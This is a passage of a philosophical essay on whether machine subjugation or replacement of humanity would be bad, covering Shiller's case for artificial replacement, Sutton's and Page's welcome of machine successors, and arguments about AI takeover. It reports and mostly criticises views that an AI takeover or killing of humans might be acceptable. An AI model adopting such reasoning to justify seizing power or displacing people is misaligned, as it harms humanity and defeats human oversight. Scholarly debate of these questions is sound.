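On these figures, contented subjugation is bad for every human and still an improvement from a neutral standpoint. With enough machines, so is cruelty.

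The total is positive only if the machines can fare well or badly. If we thought there was only a 70% chance that they can, the expected gain would be 70 billion, and contented subjugation would be 10 billion worse than freedom. It must also make sense to add one individual's gains to another's losses, which Rawls and Taurek doubted. And if the 20 billion machines would exist only because machines had taken power, the total also depends on whether creating happy beings makes the world better.

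The machines' gain must come from *ruling* us, and this is the easiest condition to overlook. A flourishing machine civilisation might contain an enormous amount of welfare, but if it could flourish just as well beside free humans, subjugating us adds nothing to the total. The machines might gain land or energy, or security if free humans would keep trying to switch them off. They would probably gain most if humans would otherwise own them. The alternative would then be that we subjugate them, and a neutral observer has no reason to prefer humans as masters simply because they are human. This gives Chalmers a second reason to hedge, because some of what we would mind about subjugation is losing our position at the top, which may not be a loss from a neutral standpoint.

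Losing our freedom is different because Nagel gives freedom neutral value. On his view, the 80 billion in the contented case is a neutral loss, even though the total is positive. If a dam brings electricity to a city but floods a village, someone with no connection to either place can approve of the dam and still regret the flooding. So subjugation could be subjectively bad, objectively bad in one respect, and objectively good overall.

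A hedonist would fill in the table differently. If contented humans enjoyed life as much as before, their loss would be zero. If the machines also cured their diseases, these humans would gain, and the outcome would not even be subjectively bad. So Chalmers's claim is true of every kind of subjugation only if something besides pleasure matters. Otherwise, he must have meant only subjugation that makes people enjoy life less.

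People who believe in rights will object to weighing the machines' gains against human losses at all. Hardly anyone thinks we need to compare the owners' gains with the slaves' losses before condemning a plantation. Some who reject the trade say that nobody may subjugate people even if the result would be better. Some republicans, such as Rainer Forst, treat non-domination as a constraint in this way instead of one good among others. This is a judgement about the act, so someone who makes it can still admit that the outcome is good. Others say that gains from subjugating people don't count in an outcome's favour, just as a torturer's enjoyment doesn't make torture any better. The contented case would then come to −80 billion, and subjugation would be objectively bad however many machines there were.

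Ignoring the gains seems right when they are luxuries, but is less convincing when the machines would otherwise be enslaved, or when, as in Luck's story, subjugating humans is the only way to stop them from exterminating everyone else.

### When subjugation would be worse than extinction

A person in agony with no prospect of relief may prefer to die, and a whole population could be in the same position. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that some fates are worse than extinction, just as some are worse than death. They cite a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed said that being incontinent, unable to get out of bed or dependent on a feeding tube would be worse than death. As they note, these were largely predictions, and some of the patients might have adapted and found such a life worth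 living. But they also mention people who have chosen euthanasia over continuing to live with their condition, which is better evidence.

They compare a population with nobody at all by counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and a person who never exists as 0. If machines ruled 8 billion people, with 5 billion mostly unhappy and the other 3 billion mostly happy, the total would be −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. This method can badly underestimate cruelty because it counts a life made unhappy by a dull job the same as a life of torture. On the finer scale used above, cruel subjugation is worse than extinction, while neglect and contentment are better because people's lives are still worth living.

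Few people who value freedom would deny that contentment has value even without it. A republican thinks the slave of a kindly master is unfree, but doesn't think she would be better off dead. She may have children, friends and songs, and hope to be free one day.

How bad subjugation would be depends greatly on whether humanity could realistically hope to escape. Suppose that machines torment humanity for two centuries, in which 16 billion people live lives that are worse than nothing. If there were then a 10% chance of escape into the future Sagan described, with its 500 trillion people, the expected number of later lives would be 50 trillion. On the total view, enduring this would be much better than dying out, provided the later lives were good. If there were no escape, the 500 trillion people would be victims too, and survival would be far worse than extinction, which is also permanent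 but doesn't get worse with time.

Sotala and Gloor similarly distinguish net suffering outcomes, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, from pan-generational ones, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live. They think classical utilitarians could accept a period of net suffering if enough happiness followed, but would always want to avoid the pan-generational kind. People who agree with Crisp that nothing can make up for torture would not accept even the two centuries.

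In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He describes it as a world in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Such a world need not be cruel. Suppose machines keep a million humans in a pleasant reserve for 10 million years. With lifespans of 100 years, 100 billion people would live there, and all of them might be happy, but they would be only 0.02% of Sagan's 500 trillion. Anyone who thinks extinction is terrible because of the people who would never live should therefore find the reserve almost as terrible, unless the machines' own lives make up the difference. The reserve will seem far better than extinction to those who care about the people who do live.

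According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people enforce the dystopia on the rest. The reserve might be a dystopia that nearly everybody wants. If so, its inhabitants would not want to escape, so it would be more likely to last than a labour camp.

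### What humans do to animals

Humans already rule billions of animals that can't challenge or end that rule. We are cruel to many farmed animals, neglect wild ones while taking their habitats, and keep pets content. The EA Forum entry suggests that some animals bred for food already live in conditions like those of an imagined dystopia.

It is difficult to condemn machines for cruelty to humans while approving of factory farms. If our much greater intelligence justified how we treat chickens, the machines' much greater intelligence would justify treating us the same way. Humans may suffer more than chickens, but that would justify giving a chicken's suffering less weight, not ignoring it. Machine rule might also be good for animals, which matters if the neutral total includes them. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens at any one time. If contenting machines closed the farms and treated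 the birds well enough to raise each one's welfare by 4, the chickens would gain at least 80 billion, the amount the humans lose in the table.

Pets are a harder comparison. Most people see nothing terrible in the life of a well-loved dog, although her owner decides when she eats, where she goes and whether she has puppies. If such a life is fine for a dog, a critic of contented subjugation has to explain why it would not be fine for us. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane has argued that most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, because they can't form and revise their own ideas of how to live. A dog doesn't want a say in the rules of the house, but being shut in a kennel is still bad for her because it deprives her of the exercise and company she needs.

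Human beings can plan their lives in a way spaniels can't. This seems a good reason to think that if machines kept us as pets, as Minsky suggested they might, we would lose something that spaniels don't. The argument doesn't depend on our planning as well as a superintelligent machine, which might consider our ability as feeble as we consider a spaniel's. A bad chess player can still want to choose her own moves, and if a grandmaster chooses them for her, she is no longer playing, even if she wins.

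## Whether replacement by machine minds could be good

Chalmers's case for replacement works only if the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He doesn't say whether he believes this. The idea has some appeal, because most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, and intelligence is the most obvious difference between the two. If intelligence is the reason, the lives of more intelligent machines might matter more than ours.

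But people differ in intelligence too. If the value of a life keeps rising with intelligence, a physicist's life is worth more than a bus driver's, and a lifeguard who can save only one of them should save the physicist. Few people would accept that. They might say instead that value stops rising at some level, such as the ability to plan one's life, and that everyone above it counts equally. In that case, the machines' extra intelligence wouldn't make their lives worth more than ours. A defender of Chalmers's condition could reply that the differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between us and a superintelligence. But the physicist's life would still be worth slightly more than the bus driver's.

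### Minds that feel nothing

The condition also leaves out experience. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, yet nobody would grieve if its owner deleted it. We value intelligence in a tool because it is useful to someone, and unfeeling machines in an otherwise empty world would be useful to no one. In a person, intelligence also makes jokes, friendship and understanding possible, but these seem valuable largely because somebody experiences them. Mill thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, but both can feel, so his comparison doesn't show that intelligence is valuable without experience.

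Bostrom compares a civilisation of brilliant machines with no experiences to a Disneyland without children. A perfectionist who values knowledge for its own sake might see something good in it, as Moore did in mountains that no one sees. But to think the replacement good overall, the perfectionist would have to believe that achievements no one experiences could make up for the loss of every friendship and pleasure.

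Complexity is even less promising. Mathematicians often measure the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. A thousand letters typed at random need about 4,700 bits, because they have no pattern that would shorten the program. Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates imply that a thousand letters of ordinary English need at most about 1,300 bits, so by this measure gibberish is more than three times as complex as ordinary prose.

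Perhaps what matters is organised complexity, like that of a brain or a city. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent machines would probably kill us all, test this idea with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engineer who values complexity isn't worried about an AI's goals, since they are bound to be complex. The AI becomes superintelligent, burns humans and aliens for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, because no two puppets ever say the same thing, but the AI has no feelings and there is no audience. Anyone who values complexity for its own sake has to see something good in this outcome.

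Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, challenges the value of general intelligence by asking whether it helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to have small bodies, varied diets and somewhere to shelter, and Klotz finds no evidence that intelligence helped. He also argues that ours is the only species that has invented ways to destroy itself. He expects machines with general intelligence to run the same risk even if they share our values, because a mind that can remake its surroundings can change them in ways it doesn't foresee.

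The comparison with horseshoe crabs is a little unfair because it sets a single species against a group of related ones. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are more likely to go extinct, but that is because they have long pregnancies and small litters, which machines would not have. He partly grants that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable even if they don't help anyone survive. So his argument doesn't refute Chalmers's condition.

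How long the machines last affects what replacement might achieve. Suppose that each year of machine civilisation is worth ten years of ours, but the machines destroy themselves after 100,000 years. If humans would otherwise have lasted for Sagan's 10 million years, replacement loses nine-tenths of the value. But humans have general intelligence too, so Klotz's doubts also apply to our 10 million years.

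### What a machine's life would need

If intelligence and complexity aren't enough to make a machine's life count, we need to know what would. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine what each of the main theories of well-being requires. They focus on language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations, desires and plans.

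One of their examples is an agent in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

| Theory of well-being | What a machine would need | Whether the party planner qualifies |
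|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, with pleasure as a kind of feeling | Felt pleasure or pain | Probably not |
| Hedonism, with pleasure as an attitude | Attitudes such as wanting to be in the states it is in | Perhaps, with small changes to its design |
| Desire satisfaction | Desires | Yes, on most theories of desire |
| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge, reasoning and achievement | Plausibly |

The case that the party planner has well-being is strongest on the desire theory. Many philosophers think that wanting something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner acted this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have well-being whether or not they are conscious, though they don't claim to have proved it.

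If the desire theory is right, unfeeling machines could replace us without leaving the world empty of value. But it is hard to believe that an unfeeling machine that plans a party has a better life because people turn up. The theory also makes a good world suspiciously easy to create. Someone could fill a warehouse with computers running agents that want seven to be a prime number, and every agent would have what it wanted. A desire theorist could say that only some desires count, such as those for things the agent finds genuinely appealing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might meet this standard just by reasoning from its basic goals to its actions, which a machine could do without feeling anything. If finding something appealing means more than that, it may involve experience.

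The case for replacement is much stronger if the machines are sentient, but they would also have to enjoy their lives. Replacing humanity with trillions of miserable machines would be worse than leaving the planet empty. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could lead to an explosion of artificial suffering.

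### The case for stepping aside

The best argument for replacement doesn't use Chalmers's condition at all. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, rests on how well the machines' lives would go. In outline:

1. We will be able to create machine minds with every capacity that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
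2. We will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that wear out.
3. When we can make life much better for future generations without giving up too much ourselves, we ought to, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support much more well-being if we used them for these machines instead of for humans.
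5. So once we can make such machines, we should let our species die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. Instead, humanity could stop having children, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He thinks this would be "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't claim that we would have a duty to do it.

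To defend the third step, he points out that most of us think it wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even if the people who suffer would not otherwise have been born. He sees no clear difference between making the future worse and declining to make it better, since both choices determine which people will exist and how well off they will be. Anyone who condemns Parfit's Risky Policy will find this argument hard to reject.

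It is less clear that replacement would do us little harm. Scheffler thought that many people would despair if nobody came after them. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could even make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. This might console a novelist, who could hope for machine readers. It would console Scheffler's cancer researcher less, because machines don't get cancer, and it would not console a couple who want a baby.

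Shiller also considers the objection that human imperfections make our lives richer. He answers that we could give machines whatever imperfections are good for them, and that nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. He thinks curing human failings would be harder than building minds without them, and that humans would still need a great deal of farmland. He offers to keep a few small communities of humans to satisfy people who value humanity for the diversity it adds. But this changes the proposal, because humanity wouldn't die out if those communities could keep going. Someone who shares Frick's view that our species is valuable for its own sake might then have little to object to.

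The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacement even if it would be an improvement. He thought that if something is valuable, we have reason to keep that particular thing, and not just to maximise value in the world. A museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Cohen distinguished valuing a thing because it is precious in itself from valuing it because of its connection with oneself, as people do with a grandmother's ring. If humanity is precious in the first way, our alien astronomer has a reason to regret our replacement too, but if it is more like the ring, only we have that reason. Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement could justify giving up something valuable, so Shiller can reply that the utopia he is offering would be one.

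A more worrying problem arises if the first step is wrong. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all *animal* life, since wild animals suffer so much, and give its resources to machines. If we did this and the machines turned out to feel nothing, we would have destroyed all sentient life by mistake. Shiller admits that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious. He also says that readers may treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions must be false. Such readers could reject the assumption that we will know whether the machines we make are conscious.

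### Arrogance and the human prejudice

Others who welcome machine successors have been less particular about how the machines take over. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked his listeners to imagine that AIs stop cooperating, take over and "kill us all". He then asked whether it would be "so bad" if we weren't the final form of intelligent life. He thought it arrogant to suppose that we should last for ever.

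Perhaps replacement by machine minds could be good. But even if humans have no claim to last forever, they could still have every right not to be murdered. Similarly, a restaurant has no right to stay in business forever, but that doesn't excuse burning it down with the customers inside.

Sutton was gentler in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that whether we take pride in such successors or feel horrified by them seems to him a choice, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which would exclude the takeover he had asked his listeners to imagine. He is still enthusiastic. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him calling the outcome of superintelligent AI an "unalloyed good". The abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's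 development, which we should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Inevitability is no reason to be proud of an outcome. The Sun will probably swallow the Earth one day, but people don't look forward to that with a sense of adventure. Patel made a better point when he compared our successors to a future generation of humans. He said that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. Whether we should be pleased about our successors depends on what they would do as well as on our kinship with them.

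In a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of prejudice, calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. If this account of Page's view is accurate, the view depends on an ambiguity in "best", which can mean either most successful at competing or most valuable. Japanese knotweed is very good at competing for resources, but that doesn't make it more valuable than the plants it displaces.

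Page's charge of speciesism also doesn't apply to most people who object to replacement. Peter Singer, who popularized the term, uses it to mean giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Someone who opposes machines killing humans, and would equally oppose humans killing sentient machines, isn't doing that, and neither is someone who denies that an unfeeling machine has interests. The charge does apply to someone who would prefer humans even if the machines' lives were at least as good and nobody had to die.

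Bernard Williams defended that preference in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that the universe has no point of view and that we can only ask what matters from a human one. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought the only question left for a human philosopher who defended the aliens' plan would be "Which side are you on?"

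Singer replied that people ask the same question in racial and religious conflicts, usually to silence doubts. Williams had argued against the comparison, saying that racists rarely give "he's white" as a reason and usually invent some other excuse, whereas "she's a human being" does work as a reason for helping someone. But plenty of racists have openly given race as their reason, and being frank about an appeal to loyalty doesn't make it fair.

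Williams's question has more force when the other side is attacking. People under attack may defend themselves without proving that they are worth more than their attackers. But this wouldn't show that the aliens were wrong about which world would be better, and Shiller's scenario involves no attack. Williams gives us a good reason to resist being killed and to call replacement subjectively bad. He would have rejected the further question of whether replacement is bad from no one's point of view, but someone who accepts Nagel's argument about pain can't dismiss that question so quickly.

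### Whether the machines would be worth making way for

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the human prejudice but still think that replacement would be a catastrophe. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours, and they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once we know much more about how to do it. But they deny that the first superintelligence anyone builds would be a worthy heir. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Since most possible minds don't value variety or tolerance, it would likely take everything for itself and prevent other civilisations from existing.

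Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Shiller less than it seems. Shiller assumes that we can give the machines any character we like, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody yet knows how. Someone could agree with Shiller that we should make way for wise and happy machines, and with Yudkowsky and Soares that we would get something else. An example with invented numbers shows why control over the machines' character matters. If there were a 50% chance that the machines could feel, and a 20% chance that, if they could, they would create flourishing lives, replacement would have a 10% chance of turning out well. Even if the other outcomes were no worse than an empty universe, the good one would have to be more than ten times as valuable as a human future to make the gamble worthwhile.

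The economist Robin Hanson doubts that different values are such a problem. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies to Chalmers's claim that powerful machines with the wrong values would bring disaster. He thinks Chalmers gives no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. Our ancestors feared strangers, he argues, because they could keep the peace only with people they knew, but we now have trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between people who want very different things. Different values can even help, since your rich neighbours won't outbid you for a house with a sea view if they all prefer mountains.

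Hanson acknowledges some reason for fear, since most horses could no longer earn their keep once cars replaced them. But he argues that humans, unlike horses, can save, and that if property rights hold, modest savings now could support many descendants later. At 5% interest, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in a century.

Chalmers answers that the machines would be far more powerful than we are, so we might have too little to offer them and they might have no reason to respect our laws. He notes that invading societies did not usually bargain peacefully with indigenous ones. This seems right, because property rights protect the weak only while somebody strong enforces them. The safety of our savings would therefore depend on what the machines valued.

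Hanson's argument shows that a difference in values isn't bad in itself. A machine that loves prime numbers and hates music might be a good neighbour. But he is describing a world in which humans survive beside the machines. If the machines had replaced us, their peaceful trade with one another would be good only if they had lives worth living.

### Who counts as human

Some disagreements about replacement are hard to see because people use "humanity" differently. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who think the far future should guide what we do now, use "human" to include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. Ord likewise counts any new moral agents we create as part of humanity.

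Suppose Ann and Bob both sign a statement that human extinction would be terrible. Ann uses "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*, while Bob follows Greaves and MacAskill in including machine descendants. Three centuries later, the last biological human dies, and sentient machines go on living rich and happy lives. Ann would say that the terrible thing had happened, while Bob would say that humanity was thriving. They signed the same statement despite disagreeing about whether machines should replace all biological humans.

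The broad definition also means we learn less from being told that humanity has survived. On Bob's usage, we have to decide whether the machines have the right moral status before we know whether humans are extinct. Humanity has ended if the machines feel nothing and that disqualifies them, but not if they feel as we do. The definition is convenient as a single word for everyone who matters, but we can't use it to show that our successors matter.

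*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people leave definitions unstated. The researchers used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including premises the speakers never stated. About 40% of the premises about definitions were unstated, compared with fewer than 10% of those about present facts. On existential risk, though, the study found that the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. So different definitions of "humanity" probably don't explain why people disagree about whether AI is dangerous. They matter more when we ask, as Chalmers does, which outcomes would be good.

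### A handover and a massacre

To judge how much the manner of replacement matters, we can compare two cases with the same outcome. In both, Earth ends up with a trillion sentient machines that live well and treat one another kindly. In the first case, the machines killed all eight billion of us to bring this about. In the second, humans died out by choice over many generations.

Many people would say that the massacre was wrong whatever followed. An heir who murders his aunt and spends her money on a children's hospital is still a murderer. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision is how a supervillain behaves. The killing also makes the outcome worse than a peaceful replacement would be, because eight billion people die early. On the total view, a trillion happy machines could outweigh those deaths, though someone who rejects adding up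 lives can deny this.

Beings that massacred billions of people to get more land and energy probably wouldn't care much about anyone else's welfare either. So the two versions are less likely to have the same happy ending than the example assumes.

The peaceful version would require everyone to agree. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. But if 1% of people wanted large families, and their numbers doubled every 35 years, as we supposed for the survivors of Parfit's war, there would be eight billion humans again in about 230 years. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the people who voted against replacement would still want children. Replacement by consent would therefore probably remain incomplete unless somebody pressured those who refused. Shiller, who accepts that people may have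 a right to reproduce, would have to let them keep having children.

Replacement could also happen without violence or consent. Hanson's horses were replaced because they became too expensive to keep. If machines could outbid humans for land and energy, people might have fewer children each generation because they couldn't afford more, and no one would have asked them whether they wanted their species to end. It would be misleading to call this voluntary merely because no one used force.

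The easiest kind of replacement to accept is one in which people gradually become machines. A woman might replace a failing part of her brain with a device that does the same job, then another, until no biological tissue is left. Chalmers is fairly optimistic that a person could survive this. If people do survive it, and everyone freely chooses it, *Homo sapiens* disappears without anyone dying. There might be no particular day on which machines replaced us. But after a million years of further changes, these people might have no more in common with us than we have with a shrew.

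## Whether "bad" and "subjectively bad" understate the matter

A listener may agree that the Second World War was bad but wonder why anyone would put it so mildly. Someone could likewise accept Chalmers's sentences about destruction and subjugation but complain that they understate the matter, for any of four reasons. Chalmers doesn't say how bad either outcome would be. His phrase "at least subjectively" suggests that he can't say anything stronger about subjugation. "Bad" leaves out the possibility that somebody would be wronging the victims. And he writes so calmly that a reader might think little was at stake.

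### How bad "bad" sounds

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true statement can mislead. He thought that people in a conversation normally expect one another to be cooperative. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Gricean Conversational Implicature* (2022), he proposed several maxims that cooperative speakers follow, including one to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and another to give no more than that. Listeners rely on these maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo replies, "He fed the cat," and Aya infers that Raj didn't clean the litterbox, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it if he had. Grice called this kind of unstated suggestion a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel it without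 contradiction, as Bo would if he added, "and he did the litterbox too."

In 1972 the linguist Laurence Horn applied this idea to scales of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot". "Some of the passengers survived" is true even if they all did, but it suggests that some died. "Bad", "terrible" and "catastrophic" seem to form such a scale. A catastrophe is bad, so "destroying all sentient life would be bad" is true even if the destruction would be catastrophic. But on Horn's account, using the weaker word could suggest that the destruction would be no worse than bad.

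Few readers probably take "bad" to mean "no worse than bad". Bob van Tiel and colleagues found in 2016 that people nearly always infer "not all" from "some" but seldom infer "not hideous" from "ugly". Readers also don't need to be told that the death of all sentient life is worse than an ordinary misfortune. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, writes that most people consider extinction one of the worst things that could happen. Chalmers does grade outcomes when he has a reason to. In a footnote he describes a "singularity bomb", a machine that values above all the destruction of the planet or of a certain population, and calls it "an especially bad case".

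But replacing "bad" with "terrible" would not tell us how bad Chalmers thinks destruction would be. If only the deaths count, killing everybody is slightly worse than killing 99% of people, but if Parfit is right about the importance of the lost future, it is vastly worse. "Terrible" and "catastrophic" fit both views as well as "bad" does.

The missing information matters even more for subjugation than for the end of all sentient life, which readers can at least guess belongs near the top of any scale of badness. They can't tell where subjugation belongs, because the word covers everything from a comfortable life without self-government to torment worse than extinction.

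### What "at least" suggests

If Chalmers had written only that subjugation would be "subjectively bad", many readers would have inferred that he thought it wasn't objectively bad, just as Aya drew her conclusion about the litterbox. "At least" prevents this inference but encourages another. In Schwarz's example from *At least and Quantity Implicature*, "Al hired two cooks" suggests that Al hired no more than two, whereas "Al hired at least two cooks" suggests that the speaker isn't sure how many he hired. Chalmers's phrase similarly suggests that he isn't sure whether subjugation would also be objectively bad.

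Linguists disagree about whether this suggestion is an implicature or part of the meaning. According to the linguist Coppock, Bart Geurts and Rick Nouwen propose that it is part of the meaning. On their proposal, "Berta had at least three beers" is true only if the speaker is certain that she had three or more and thinks she may have had more than three. Chalmers's sentence would then be true only if he thinks subjugation may be objectively bad too. On either account, anyone who quotes him as saying that subjugation would be *merely* subjectively bad has misread him.

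"At least" can also express consolation. Chen (2016), in *On the Ambiguity and Unambiguity of Superlative Modifiers*, gives the example of a speaker who knows exactly how many novels Mary wrote and means that four is disappointing but good enough. Chalmers presumably doesn't intend this sense, since it would make the badness of subjugation for us a consolation.

"At least" sounds wrong when the speaker ought to know more. *Raising and resolving issues with scalar modifiers* includes an example from Nouwen, "A hexagon has at least five sides", which is true but comical because everyone who knows what a hexagon is knows that it has six. "Slavery was at least subjectively bad for the slaves" is also true, but most people would find it offensive because it suggests that the speaker is unsure whether anything was wrong with slavery except that the slaves were worse off.

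Chalmers's sentence differs from that one because we know who profited from slavery and what it did to its victims, but we don't know whether machines that ruled us could feel, or what they would gain by ruling us. Chalmers needed to know such things before he could say that subjugation would be objectively bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that speakers sometimes have to choose between saying less than their listeners want and saying something for which they lack evidence. Chalmers reasonably chose to say less, but he could also have said that, if Nagel is right about the value of freedom, subjugation would be objectively bad in at least one respect.

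"At least" suggests less uncertainty when the possibilities don't form a single scale. Mendia's *Reasoning with Partial Orders* (2016) presents experimental evidence for this difference. Someone who says that at least two guests came must think it possible that exactly two came. But someone who says that at least Ana came may know that others came too and be unsure only who they were. Chalmers writes that value comes in "at least two varieties", which he could write while being sure that subjugation is bad in a further way he doesn't name. He gives no sign of having one in mind, but there is an obvious candidate.

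### Leaving out the wrong

Chalmers's two kinds of value both evaluate outcomes, so neither has an obvious place for the complaint that somebody has wronged us. If somebody put us under the permanent control of machines without asking us, we would have that complaint even if the outcome turned out to be objectively good. A reader told that subjugation would be "at least subjectively bad" could easily miss this and conclude that our only certain objection to it is that it would be bad for us.

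The omission is easier to justify in the sentence about destruction. To call the destruction wrong, Chalmers would have had to say who caused it and what they knew, but he was asking only which outcomes are good or bad.

### A calm sentence in a list

Chalmers writes that ending disease and poverty "would be good", and in the next sentence that destroying all sentient life "would be bad". The two sentences have the same form and are about the same length, so a reader who knew nothing about the subject might think the good and the bad were roughly equal in size.

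Tone is poor evidence of what a writer thinks is at stake, though. A surgeon may describe a fatal haemorrhage calmly. Near the beginning of the same paper, Chalmers lists "an end to the human race" among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, and he calls the questions it raises "life-or-death questions that may confront us in coming decades or centuries".

Chalmers also had a good reason to be brief. He was illustrating that an explosion could have both good and bad aspects, so he needed only a few clear examples of each. Grice's maxims require as much information as the conversation needs, and "bad" was enough here. Speakers can also opt out of a maxim, according to a University of Washington handout on Grice. Chalmers does so openly by declining to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad, so we shouldn't read much into his saying no more.

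This defence works for the list, but less well for the discussion that follows, in which Chalmers asks how we should design intelligent machines to "maximize the expected value" of the outcome. To find a design's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a design has a 99% chance of ending disease and poverty, which we count as +1, and a 1% chance of destroying all sentient life. If the destruction is 10 times as bad as the benefit is good, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.1 = +0.89, and we should build the machine. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the expected value is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and we should not. Two people who disagree about how bad the destruction would be could therefore agree with everything on Chalmers's list and still disagree about whether to build the machine.

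### What people think when they think of extinction

Readers might supply the missing magnitude themselves. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people, unlike him, would think the first 99% of deaths made a bigger difference than the last 1%. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that the survivors could recover. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

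Other participants saw a different version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way". The table shows the percentage of those who gave the expected ranking who judged extinction uniquely bad.

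| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American 855 and the student sample 196. The last column comes from 71 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, so their answers to the basic question are unsurprising.

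Parfit's guess was right. But a few sentences about the future doubled the proportion of the British and American public who agreed with him, which suggests that many people answering the basic question had simply not thought about it. Schubert and colleagues also think that concern for the victims draws attention away from the future, because more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when nobody died. (The effect of sterility on the Americans was small enough to be chance.)

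The people who disagreed with Parfit weren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone with a person-affecting view should say that the first 80% of deaths make the greater difference, and half of the British participants still said so after the reminder. They weren't necessarily indifferent to future people either. *Responsibility to future generations*, which draws on surveys in 34 countries, finds that people care about future generations even when this means giving up benefits now. But someone can want future people to have clean air without thinking it would be a loss if no future people existed.

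Not everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad". *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also allowed people to answer "good" or "neither". In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said extinction within about a century would be bad, while 7% to 9% said it would be good. The answers depended on how the researchers asked. In one of the American samples, 66% of 251 people called extinction bad, but 74% then put it above the midpoint of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". So at least 19 people who had just not called extinction bad rated it above the midpoint.

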